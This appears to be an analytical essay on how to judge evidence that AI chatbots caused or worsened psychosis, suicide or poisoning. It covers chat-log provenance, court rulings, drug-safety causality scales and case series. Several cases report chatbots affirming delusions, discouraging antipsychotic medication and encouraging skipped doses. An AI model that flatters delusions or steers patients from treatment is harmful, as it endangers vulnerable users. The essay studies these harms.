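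The Raines' lawyers base part of their case on influences hidden from the chat log. They allege that ChatGPT's memory stockpiled intimate details about Adam and that OpenAI changed its instructions on suicide twice. In May 2024, they say, OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse such conversations with one to stay in them and make users feel heard, and in February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its category of disallowed content. Adam's use rose steeply after the second change. His log can show when the rise happened, but he had also been growing more attached to ChatGPT for months, and the log wouldn't ordinarily show which instructions the model received on a given night.

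Submitted logs often don't even include the model's name. Moore and colleagues couldn't determine which model nine of their 19 participants had used. Among the chats whose model they could identify, 81% were with GPT-4o and 11.8% were with GPT-5, which was too few GPT-5 chats to conclude how the two models differed. Even if the messages were shocking, a regulator couldn't use these logs to determine whether an update had fixed a problem.

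### The bromide case

Some published cases have no log at all. One is *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases by the doctors of a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had in fact been poisoning himself by replacing table salt (sodium chloride) for three months with sodium bromide he bought online. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

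As he recovered from the resulting psychosis, the man explained that he had decided to cut chloride out of his diet after reading about the dangers of salt. He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can be swapped for chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The doctors' sentence doesn't make clear whether that qualification came from ChatGPT, from the patient or from them. The man ignored a warning sign if ChatGPT wrote it, but he may never have seen one if the doctors added it.

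The doctors had no access to the conversation. They inferred from the dates that the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors acknowledged that they would never know with certainty what answer the man received.

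Their test is a reconstructed log, so it can only show that such an answer was possible. The question, as they report it, didn't mention food. Bromide is a reasonable answer for a chemist, but a question about seasoning might have got a different reply. The man's earlier messages could also have made bromide more or less likely to come up. He may have used the other version, and replies vary by chance.

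Asking ChatGPT more times would have helped a little. If the doctors had asked ten times and never seen bromide, the true rate of bad answers could still have been as high as about 26%, because at that rate ten good answers in a row happen one time in 20. Failing to reproduce the bad answer therefore wouldn't have ruled out that ChatGPT gave it to the man. Reproducing it even once shows that ChatGPT can give such an answer, which makes the man's story more believable but doesn't confirm it.

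When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services aren't meant for diagnosis or treatment. The reply didn't help establish what ChatGPT had told the man. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) were better able to establish what a chatbot had told their 26-year-old patient, because they could review her chat logs. Their report, *You're Not Crazy*, takes its title from one of the chatbot's reassurances to her.

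### What people remember

Without a log, a report depends on memory, and knowing how events turned out changes how people remember what came before. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

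People who have come out of a delusional spiral describe it knowing how it ended. One of the nine people interviewed by Yang and colleagues described the chatbot as "planting seeds of grandiosity". That may be fair, but it is an interpretation the person made after deciding that the ideas were grandiose. Hindsight can also lead people to blame themselves too much and the product too little. Another participant had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, so some of what that person now believes about the spiral may have come from the chatbot.

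Psychosis may also distort a user's memory of who said what. Experiments have repeatedly found that people with schizophrenia are more likely than others to remember words they produced themselves as coming from someone else. This mistake is especially serious in a chatbot case, where the dispute is often over who first suggested that the user was a prophet or a target. Most of this research involved people with a lasting illness, and it may not apply to someone who was psychotic for two weeks and recovered.

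A former patient's account can still have value. In the bromide case, the man had been wrong about his neighbour while he was ill. A blood test confirmed what he said about the bromide once he had improved, but no test could confirm his memory of ChatGPT.

Relatives and clinicians usually know less about the chats than the user does. Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. They also note that clinicians mostly see whatever chatbot output a patient chooses to bring. They relay a suggestion that clinicians invite patients to bring their prompts too, which would at least let a doctor see what the chatbot was answering.

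### How investigators have checked logs

When journalists confirm the events in a log, as they did for some of the logs in the study by Moore and colleagues, that is good evidence that the person existed and the crisis happened. It is weaker evidence that the chatbot wrote any particular sentence, because someone could alter a reply without changing the events journalists check, such as a hospital stay or a lost job. Interviews with the same users have a similar limit, because the person being interviewed also supplied the log and may have reread it beforehand.

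A better check is to watch the user log in and download the export again, then compare the two files. This catches edits to the first file, though not chats the user had already deleted. The provider could settle most disputes by comparing the log with its own records, but it has little reason to share evidence against itself, and protecting the user's privacy is a defensible reason to refuse.

A court can compel the provider to hand over its records. Victims, families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and the company tried to keep Van Rootselaar's logs sealed. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that they be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The release will let readers check some of what Mother Jones published from unnamed sources against the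 court record. The Canadian Press reports that the plaintiffs had also asked her to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused because ChatGPT's replies to someone who had identified herself as a minor are a central issue in the case.

OpenAI had also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts providers from disclosing the contents of their users' communications. Corley found that the company hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Other judges could decide differently, but if they agree, people suing a chatbot company will find it easier to get logs from the company and won't have to depend on the user's copy.

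### What US courts require

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers a record must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what they claim. This standard is low. Someone who took part in the conversation can testify that the log is accurate, or a lawyer can point to details that only the user would have known. The other side may still argue that the log is fake, and the jury decides whether it is authentic.

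Under Rule 902, a qualified person can certify in writing that an electronic system produces accurate records, or that a copy matches the original, so that no witness has to testify to it. The usual way to check a copy is with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. In practice, changing even one character changes the hash. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since the hash was first calculated, but it doesn't show whether the user edited a reply before then.

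Under Rule 106, when one side introduces part of a record, the other can require any other part that in fairness the court should consider at the same time. The Raine case is in a California state court, whose own rules also let an opponent bring in the rest of a conversation on the same subject. Newspapers and incident databases have no equivalent rule. A company that thinks a published excerpt is unfair can complain, but it usually can't publish the rest without exposing the user.

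An admitted log can still contain false statements. A certified record can prove that a user wrote "I haven't slept for three days" at 4 a.m. and that the chatbot answered, but it doesn't prove that the user had gone without sleep.

### Who keeps the record, and for how long

OpenAI usually erases its copy of a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. For several months in 2025, a court order in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit required it to keep many deleted chats. A family that finds a relative's conversations a year after the relative's death can save what is still in the account, but the deleted parts may no longer exist.

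Every extra person who handles a log adds a step that someone may later have to explain. The Human Line Project removed identifying details from its logs, with users' consent. This protected the users but left Moore and colleagues with an edited copy and no demographic information. A sealed original and a list of what the project had removed would have let later investigators check the edited copy.

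The company that holds the chats can also be sold. When Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, went bankrupt in 2026, it planned to sell its platform together with users' chats. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the opening bid depended on a court order allowing the transfer. In November, 42 attorneys general objected. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

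The attorneys general were mainly worried about privacy. The Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) explains that the buyer wouldn't have had to honour requests to delete data and could have resold the chats. But the details also matter for evidence. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, and with a risk score if Character.AI had flagged the user. Such scores could help show what the company knew about someone before a tragedy. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it, and the only Character.AI employee it would have had to hire was the top lawyer. A new owner like this might have the logs but nobody who could explain under oath how the old system had recorded them.

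*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) confirms that Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The company says that user data will move with the platform, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Keeping children's chats away from the buyer is sensible, but several families have sued Character.AI over the deaths of minors, and those chats may be the best evidence in such cases. The court could satisfy both concerns by having a neutral custodian keep a sealed copy that only litigants with permission could use.

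### A scale of provenance

A published case would be easier to judge if it came with a grade for where its log came from. The grade needs a separate note on coverage, such as "whole account", "one conversation" or "excerpts", because even a certified log may be incomplete. The scale below leaves out reruns because they are evidence about the chatbot and not about the original conversation. A rerun that supports a retelling therefore doesn't raise the retelling's grade.

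| Grade | Source of the log | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| A | The provider's own record, certified or produced in court | Exact quotations and times. If the record covers the whole account, also how often the chatbot did something and what it never did. Blaming a particular version or instruction requires the provider to disclose those too. |
| B | An export or shared page that an independent person retrieves from the provider's site, with the user's help | Exact quotations, with little risk of tampering. Deleted chats and other accounts may be missing. |
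| C | An export that the user or a relative sends in, preferably after someone has confirmed the surrounding events | Patterns across many messages, and quotations that nobody disputes. A serious accusation that rests on one sentence needs a check at grade A or B. |
| D | Screenshots, copied text or excerpts in a complaint, with no fuller record to compare | A reason to believe that the chatbot probably wrote those words. It can't establish what led up to them or how typical they were. |
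| E | A retelling from memory, first-hand or second-hand | That the person reports using a chatbot and taking a certain idea from it, as in the bromide case. It justifies looking for the log, but not quoting the chatbot. |

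## Whether the chatbot caused the harm in one person's case

A certified log can prove what a chatbot wrote to a man in the days before doctors detained him, but it can't show that he would have stayed well without the chatbot, because nobody can observe the same days without it. Doctors have the same problem when a patient falls ill after taking a drug. They can't solve it, but they have rules that make their guesses less arbitrary, and those rules partly work for chatbots.

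### How drug safety judges a single patient

If a woman gets a rash while taking an antibiotic, her doctor would want to know when it began, because the drug can't have caused a rash that came before the first tablet. If the rash fades after she stops the antibiotic, that is a positive dechallenge, which is weak evidence because most rashes fade anyway. If the rash comes back when she takes the drug again, that is a positive rechallenge, which is stronger evidence because a coincidence would have had to happen twice. A rash that gets worse at a higher dose also suggests that the drug is responsible. The doctor has to weigh all this against alternative causes, such as a virus or a new soap.

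In 1981 Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto turned these considerations into a questionnaire, now known as the Naranjo scale. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver damage from drugs, gives the questions and the points:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event come after the person took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
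| 3. Did it improve when the person stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when the person took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it return when the person took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did blood or other fluids contain a toxic concentration of the drug? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
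| 9. Had the person reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

"Do not know" scores 0, and totals run from −4 to 13. The drug counts as a definite cause at 9 or more, a probable one at 5 to 8, a possible one at 1 to 4, and a doubtful one at 0 or less.

Some of the instructions matter a great deal for chatbots. Improvement doesn't count on question 3 if it came from treating the underlying illness. A "no" on question 5 earns two points only if a systematic search excluded other causes. An alternative cause such as heavy cocaine use lowers the score by a point, but a risk factor such as a family history of mania does not. Question 10 is only about whether the event happened, so a doctor who sees that a patient is manic has confirmed the event, whatever caused it.

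The other common method comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, and goes by the name WHO-UMC. It has no points. The assessor reads the whole case and picks one of six categories:

- Certain: the timing fits, nothing else explains the event, it eased as expected when the drug stopped, and it returned on rechallenge if the doctors needed one.
- Probable: the timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the event eased when the drug stopped. No rechallenge is necessary.
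- Possible: the timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event.
- Unlikely: the timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations.
- Conditional: the assessor needs more information and is trying to get it.
- Unassessable: the information is missing or contradictory, and nobody can fix that.

"Conditional" is a useful category for a chatbot case in which the family is still waiting for the log.

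### How far assessors agree

In the Toronto group's test, the assessors agreed much more when they used the scale. Kappa was at least 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.37 when they used only their judgment. But the assessors had designed the scale themselves, and they tested it on published case reports, which are usually more complete than hospital notes.

Other raters have agreed less when using it. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators scored 40 cases and reached a kappa of 0.45. LiverTox cites a study of 225 suspected liver injuries in which two reviewers agreed 45% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17.

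Experts can agree less when they answer explicit questions than when they rely on an overall impression. In *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017), four experienced assessors in Cape Town judged 48 hospital cases. For each case, two of them used WHO-UMC, which relies on overall judgment, and the other two used a flowchart that the Liverpool group had adapted from Naranjo's questions. The WHO-UMC pairs chose the same category in 34 cases (kappa 0.61) and the flowchart pairs in 22 (kappa 0.27). The sample is small, and the assessors were more used to free judgment. But Mouton and colleagues also mention two earlier comparisons in which the Naranjo scale itself did no better than free judgment.

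The assessors disagreed most about how likely it was that an underlying disease explained the event. Pharmacists and physicians also gave different answers to the Naranjo team's question about other causes. This is a problem for chatbot cases, because most of them depend on whether something else caused the harm.

*Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* (Hariri, 2026) describes a 27-year-old soldier who became paranoid about three and a half months after starting tuberculosis treatment. Doctors have known for decades that cycloserine, one of his drugs, can cause psychosis. He had no psychiatric history, he denied using illicit drugs, and his brain scans were normal. After three and a half weeks on an antipsychotic, he had improved only partly, but two days after he stopped taking cycloserine, doctors rated his symptoms at about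 half their original severity. Even so, Hariri scored the case 4, or "possible", because the patient was also taking other drugs that act on the nervous system. Answering "no" to question 5 would have raised the score to 7, or "probable". Hariri also gave two different totals for the same case, since the abstract reports a score of 5, though it still calls the case "possible".

### Scoring a case of mania after psychedelic drugs

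*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, by Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin, is a good case to score because it includes the patient's medical history, his partner's account and a transcript. The patient was in his thirties and had no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and some liquid psilocybin, about a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He also talked at length with ChatGPT and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected.

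ChatGPT told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it assured him he was expanding, not broken. But it also gave some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and said a chatbot's advice had influenced him. The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act.

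Shah and Morrin didn't use the Naranjo scale. The scores below come from one strict reading of their report, first for the claim that ChatGPT caused the mania and then for the claim that it made the mania worse.

| Question | Caused | Worsened | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Earlier reports | 0 | 0 | There are published cases, but none is conclusive. |
| 2. Timing | 0 | +2 | The conversation began after he took the drugs, and it isn't clear whether his first symptoms came before it. His ideas became more grandiose during it. |
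| 3. Dechallenge | 0 | 0 | He stopped using ChatGPT, but he also started olanzapine, slept and took no more drugs. |
| 4. Rechallenge | 0 | 0 | Nobody tried it. |
| 5. Other causes | −1 | −1 | The drugs and lack of sleep could have started the mania or worsened it. |
| 6. Placebo | 0 | 0 | Doesn't apply. |
| 7. Blood level | 0 | 0 | Doesn't apply. |
| 8. Dose | 0 | 0 | The report doesn't compare his daily hours of use with his symptoms. |
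| 9. Earlier reaction | 0 | 0 | He had used AI for several years with no reported trouble. |
| 10. Objective evidence | +1 | +1 | Clinicians examined him and read the transcript. |
| Total | 0 (doubtful) | 2 (possible) | |

A more lenient assessor could accept the earlier reports on question 1, count his years of ordinary use as exposure on question 2, and give a point for dechallenge, as Hariri did despite the antipsychotic. Both totals would then be 4, which is still only "possible". No generous reading gets the case to "probable" as long as it loses a point on question 5, and it has to lose that point because he has taken so much psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine.

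Under LiverTox's instructions, assessors score each suspected cause separately and blame the one with the highest total. Scored together on the same strict reading, the drugs get 3, because their link with psychosis is well known and they clearly came first. So the scale favours the drugs, which Shah and Morrin also considered the more likely cause. But blaming a single cause doesn't suit a case in which drugs may have started an episode that a chatbot then prolonged. The instructions tell assessors to consider interactions but give no points for them.

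### What the scale misses when the suspect is a chatbot

Some of the questions transfer quite well. Hours of use or number of messages can stand in for dose, and taking away the phone is a dechallenge. But chatbot users set their own dose, and a manic person who can't sleep has more hours to chat. Three hours of chat about recipes is also a different exposure from three hours about prophecy, so the number of messages that affirmed a false belief may be a better measure.

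The questions about placebo and blood levels don't apply to chatbots. A log can show exactly what someone read, but there is no known level at which flattery becomes harmful. If deliberate rechallenge is also ruled out, a person's first episode can score at most 8, which is too low for a rating of "definite".

Low scores are normal for drugs too. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026), experts scored 1,562 pairings of a drug with a suspected reaction, taken from 215 reports to the US drug regulator. They rated 867 doubtful, 685 possible, 10 probable and none definite. The answers on rechallenge, placebo, blood level, dose and earlier reactions scored 0 every time, largely because such reports seldom contain the information. A "doubtful" rating can therefore result from missing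 information, and a chatbot company shouldn't present one as proof that its product didn't cause the harm.

The scale also has no question about what was said in the conversation, which is the best evidence a chatbot log provides. When the man refused olanzapine, he gave a reason, and the transcript shows ChatGPT discouraging the drug. A drug side effect such as a rash contains no similar evidence of its cause. The claim that ChatGPT contributed to the refusal is therefore much stronger than the claim that it caused the mania, although both would be rated "possible" at best on the scale.

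Even the stronger claim is open to doubt, because people with mania often refuse treatment without a chatbot's encouragement. This man accepted olanzapine on the ward, where staff had banned ChatGPT, which fits the claim. But he also seems to have had his own objections, since he refused it again weeks later in a private hospital, and the report doesn't link that refusal to a chatbot.

### "Caused", "worsened" and compared with what

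The claim that ChatGPT caused the man's mania means that he wouldn't have become manic without it, while the claim that it worsened the mania means that he would have been less ill, or ill for a shorter time. The second claim could be true even if the drugs started the mania, so his lack of sleep and the cocaine are weaker evidence against it. But supporting it requires different evidence, about how ill he was before the conversation and how the illness would normally have progressed, because mania often escalates for a while without any encouragement.

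Clinicians seem to find that chatbots worsen existing symptoms more often than they set off new ones. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched psychiatric records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened their psychosis. They classed the chatbot in 18 cases as an amplifier of existing symptoms, and in three as a catalyst that set off symptoms in a previously healthy person. In most of the others, the chatbot was the subject of the delusion.

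The classification relied on notes rather than chat logs, and Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation. Also, 25 of the 28 patients had a history of psychiatric medication, so few could have counted as previously healthy. Three out of 28 is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots make healthy people ill.

Both claims also leave open what to compare the chatbot with. "Without ChatGPT" could mean a week with no chatbot, or a week with one that told the man to see a doctor. He reports that a different language model suggested seeing a doctor when he gave it the same prompt. A doctor deciding whether to ban chatbots on a ward needs the first comparison, while a court deciding whether a product was defectively designed needs the second. A chatbot could be harmful by one comparison and not by the other. For example, if the man would have ignored advice to see a doctor,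 ChatGPT's bad replies made little difference, even if he lost sleep because of hours of chatting.

### A relapse that looks like a rechallenge

The 26-year-old medical professional in *You're Not Crazy* became ill twice, both times while using ChatGPT. On its face, that is a positive rechallenge.

The patient's brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she started using ChatGPT for everyday questions and to find out whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night, she gave it details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him, but it listed traces of him online and described "digital resurrection tools". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him.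 The doctors stopped her stimulant, tapered her antidepressant and gave her antipsychotics. After seven days her delusions were gone and she went home.

Three months later the delusions about her brother returned, and she went back to hospital for three days. She had been using ChatGPT heavily again, but her outpatient psychiatrist had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant, and she had just lost sleep during air travel. Her account had also moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". A rechallenge is supposed to change only one thing, but this relapse followed at least four changes, all of them plausible contributors.

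An assessor who ignored the other changes could give her two points for rechallenge and one for recovering in hospital, raising her score from 2 ("possible") to 5 ("probable"). A reader who knew the case only from a later review might well do this. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists her lost sleep and stimulant use as background vulnerabilities, but describes the relapse only as a recurrence "with continued AI use after medication discontinuation".

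The second episode is evidence against the simplest explanation of the first, that ChatGPT caused it. Pierre and colleagues write that the new delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which supports the possibility that its role was more coincidental than causal. If she could become deluded without a flattering chatbot in the autumn, she might have done so in the summer too. But a first episode can make a second easier to trigger, and she already had the delusion about her brother to return to.

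They state that they read her chat logs from the period leading up to her first admission, and they conclude from these that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the first delusions. They don't say what their account of the second episode is based on, so it may depend more on what she told them. An outside psychiatrist told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. That is surely right, but hardly anything in psychiatry has a sole cause, and a contributing cause can still be worth removing.

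### Why nobody repeats the exposure on purpose

A proper rechallenge is an n-of-1 trial, an experiment that alternates exposure and no exposure in one person on a schedule fixed in advance. In an observed case, the patient, the family or the doctor decides when to make changes, usually based on how the patient is feeling.

That difference can mislead everybody involved. In *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 people who had given up statins, a type of cholesterol drug, because of side effects such as aching muscles. Each received 12 bottles, one per month in random order. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. The participants rated their symptoms every day from 0 to 100.

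The average symptom score was 8.0 in the months without tablets, 16.3 on the statin and 15.4 on the placebo. Taking a tablet made people feel worse, but the placebo produced about nine-tenths of the increase seen with the statin. Dechallenge, or stopping the tablets, did not distinguish the statin from the placebo. Symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when people stopped the statin and 60% of the occasions when they stopped the placebo.

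Expectation probably explains much of this, and it would matter less for psychosis, which other people can see. A second problem applies fully to chatbots. Howard, Wood and Francis (2022), in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, point out that people tend to stop a drug when their symptoms are at their worst and can only improve, and restart it when they feel well and can only get worse. Families likewise take away the phone at the height of a crisis. Most acute episodes would ease somewhat in the following weeks anyway, particularly in hospital, so the chatbot will seem to have caused the episode whether or not it did.

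A trial like this could test for a mild effect of chatbots that wears off quickly. For example, a volunteer who sleeps badly after late-night chats could use a flattering model in some weeks and a plainer one in others, without knowing which was which. The design doesn't suit psychosis, because the symptoms have to clear between periods and the person has to return to roughly the same starting point, which may not happen after a psychotic episode.

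Re-exposing the patient to the chatbot would also be wrong. The statin trial excluded people who had had dangerous side effects, and its participants could stop the tablets as soon as they felt too unwell. Someone whose delusions return may not recognise them, may no longer be able to consent, and could die or hurt someone before anyone steps in. The patient would also gain very little. People in the statin trial wanted to know whether they could safely take a drug that prevents heart attacks, and half of them were back on statins six months after it ended. A patient who suspects that a chatbot made her psychotic can avoid it. Researchers can replay her conversation to another model, but that does not re-expose her to the chatbot.

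The Naranjo scale lets an assessor answer "yes" to the rechallenge question without a rechallenge if repeating the exposure would be unethical and the causal link is already well known. Repeating the exposure would be unethical in chatbot cases too, but the causal link is not well known.

### A new diagnosis and a failed treatment

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, intermittent confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had a fast heartbeat and a slight fever, believed she was someone of great importance, and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. When her parents confiscated her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. The chatbot had told her that a crush felt the same way about her, and had suggested that she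 had supernatural powers.

Fever and confusion can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain, so the doctors admitted her to a children's ward. They investigated extensively and found no underlying physical disease. The mania cleared over three weeks of intensive treatment at home with olanzapine and a short course of sedatives. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed, and her final diagnosis was bipolar disorder.

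This diagnosis is the strongest rival explanation. Bipolar disorder produces mania in people who have never used a chatbot, and she had relatives with mood disorders. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks, was under pressure at school, and had probably had a virus. But bipolar disorder better explains why she was prone to mania than why she became manic that week. A chatbot might bring forward an episode that would otherwise have come at 16, and that would still be a real harm to a child. Aquilina claims only that chatbots may precipitate or prolong serious illness in combination with other risks.

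The girl's depression shows that the answer to question 5 can change after a case seems to be over. A blood test can reveal poisoning and a scan can reveal a tumour, but no test can rule out that a first manic episode is the start of bipolar disorder. The young man who became manic over eight weeks of ChatGPT use had no drug use or family history, so his case looks much clearer than hers. He would still need years of follow-up before anyone could give the two points for having no alternative cause. Shah and Morrin say the same about their patient.

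*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case in which the chatbot can't have started the illness, at least judging by the order of events. A 19-year-old man already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission when he was diagnosed and prescribed paliperidone, an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had hardly improved, and he was now spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

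The claim is that Noah led him to miss doses and that the missed doses kept him ill. The second part is easy to believe, because antipsychotics have to be taken to work, and he became more stable as he kept up with long-acting injections. The first part is weaker. He had avoided drinking water for fear of dissolving the coded messages, so he was already having strange ideas about what he swallowed, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that he may have skipped doses because he didn't think he was ill.

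His recovery doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, because over about three months he had the injections, weekly sessions about how chatbots work, a support group and much less time with Noah. His clinicians call the case a vignette and don't mention reading the conversations. The safety plan they made with him included deleting his chat history. That was reasonable care for someone so attached to a chatbot, but it may have destroyed the only record of whether Noah first suggested skipping doses or merely agreed with the idea. Making a sealed copy beforehand would have been easy and would have preserved that record.

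### When the illness comes first

The 19-year-old's chatbot use rose after he became ill. Reverse causation, in which the harm leads to the exposure, is a serious rival explanation in all of these cases. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep less, withdraw from friends and see meanings that other people can't. A chatbot is available at 3 a.m. and will discuss those meanings. The heavy use would then be a symptom of the illness, but the log would look much the same as if the chatbot had caused it.

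There is some general evidence for this. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes that people at raised risk of psychosis are more likely to use digital media in problematic ways. Abesadze and colleagues include a survey of 1,004 Chinese university students that linked chatbot dependence with depression, but the students were surveyed only once, so it can't show whether the dependence or the depression came first.

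The Vanderbilt data are consistent with causation in either direction. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis seemed to worsen with chatbot use, 17 were in their first episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. Early psychosis may make people more vulnerable to a chatbot's agreement. It may also be when they most want someone to explain what is happening to them. Or clinicians may simply ask more questions when a patient is new.

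A chatbot may have made a person's illness worse even if the illness came first. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a loop in which existing symptoms increase chatbot use, which then makes the symptoms worse. The two-way pattern that Mehta and colleagues found in users' logs is compatible with such a loop.

The order of events also determines how to treat lost sleep, which appears in most of these cases. The medical professional first went without sleep at work, before she opened ChatGPT, so that sleep loss is a confounder. She spent the next sleepless night talking to the chatbot. If the chatbot kept her awake, that lost sleep is part of how it harmed her, and an assessor who subtracts a point for it is mistaking the chatbot's effect for an alternative cause. The 13-year-old recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to what felt like a replacement friend. In her case, it's hard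 to say how much of the insomnia came from mania rather than the conversation.

Investigators can sometimes tell whether the symptoms or the heavy chatbot use came first from records that don't depend on the chatbot or on anybody's memory. For example, a watch might show a woman's sleep falling from seven hours to four on 1 March, while her account export shows her chatbot use rising from 20 minutes a day to three hours on 5 March. In that case, something was probably wrong before the heavy use began. If her use rose first and her sleep fell four days later, the chatbot would be a more likely cause. Messages to friends, work emails and bank statements can date the first odd idea or reckless purchase in the same way. None of the four case reports compares the dates of chats and symptoms like this, although at least two of the patients had given their doctors the logs.

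## What many reports together can and cannot show

The best reason to gather many reports is that explanations that differ from person to person matter less as the number of cases grows. Psychedelic drugs might explain one man's mania and a stimulant one woman's delusions, but neither can explain hundreds of cases. Lost sleep is harder to dismiss because it appears in so many of them. Collecting more reports also doesn't reduce an error that affects every report. For example, if only people who blame a chatbot fill in a form about chatbot harm, everyone who responds will blame a chatbot, whether there are ten responses or a thousand.

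### 185 reports from one support group

The Human Line Project collected a much larger case series through its website than the hospital studies in Denmark and Tennessee did. Between August 2025 and February 2026, visitors could fill in one form about harm to themselves or another about harm to someone else. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues analysed the answers in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026). Hamilton Morrin, a London psychiatrist, also co-wrote the report on the man who became manic after taking psychedelics.

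The forms received 237 responses. The researchers dropped 52 that were empty, too short on detail or duplicates, which left 95 first-hand reports and 90 second-hand ones, mostly from close relatives and partners. Pairs of raters with clinical experience then coded what each report described. They found delusions in 102 reports (55%), and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Thirty-nine reports mentioned a hospital admission and 31 a lost job. Four of the second-hand reports described a suicide.

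The raters often disagreed. They chose the same rating 71% of the time on whether a report described delusions (kappa 0.52). Agreement was lower on whether the person had developed a new mental illness (kappa 0.35). Morrin settled the disagreements, so the published counts depend a good deal on one person's reading of some very short accounts. The count of 83 people with a suspected new illness is especially unreliable.

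The reports also don't show that chatbots validated delusions about half the time. The raters had survey answers, not chat logs, and a report that doesn't mention validation may come from a mother who never saw the messages. The other 52 reports mostly don't mention validation. Raters found a chatbot challenging someone's beliefs in only three of the 185 reports, but neither form included a question about that.

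Etienne Brisson, who runs the Human Line Project, co-wrote the paper, and Morrin and the senior author have received funding from OpenAI for other research. Any bias from these interests would at least run in opposite directions, and the King's College London team did the coding independently of Brisson's group. Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and say they do not estimate prevalence or prove causation.

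### Why relatives reported so much more isolation

The largest difference between the two groups was in social isolation, which the raters found in 84.4% of second-hand reports and 30.5% of first-hand ones. One possible explanation is that people absorbed in a chatbot don't notice that they have withdrawn from everyone else, but their families do.

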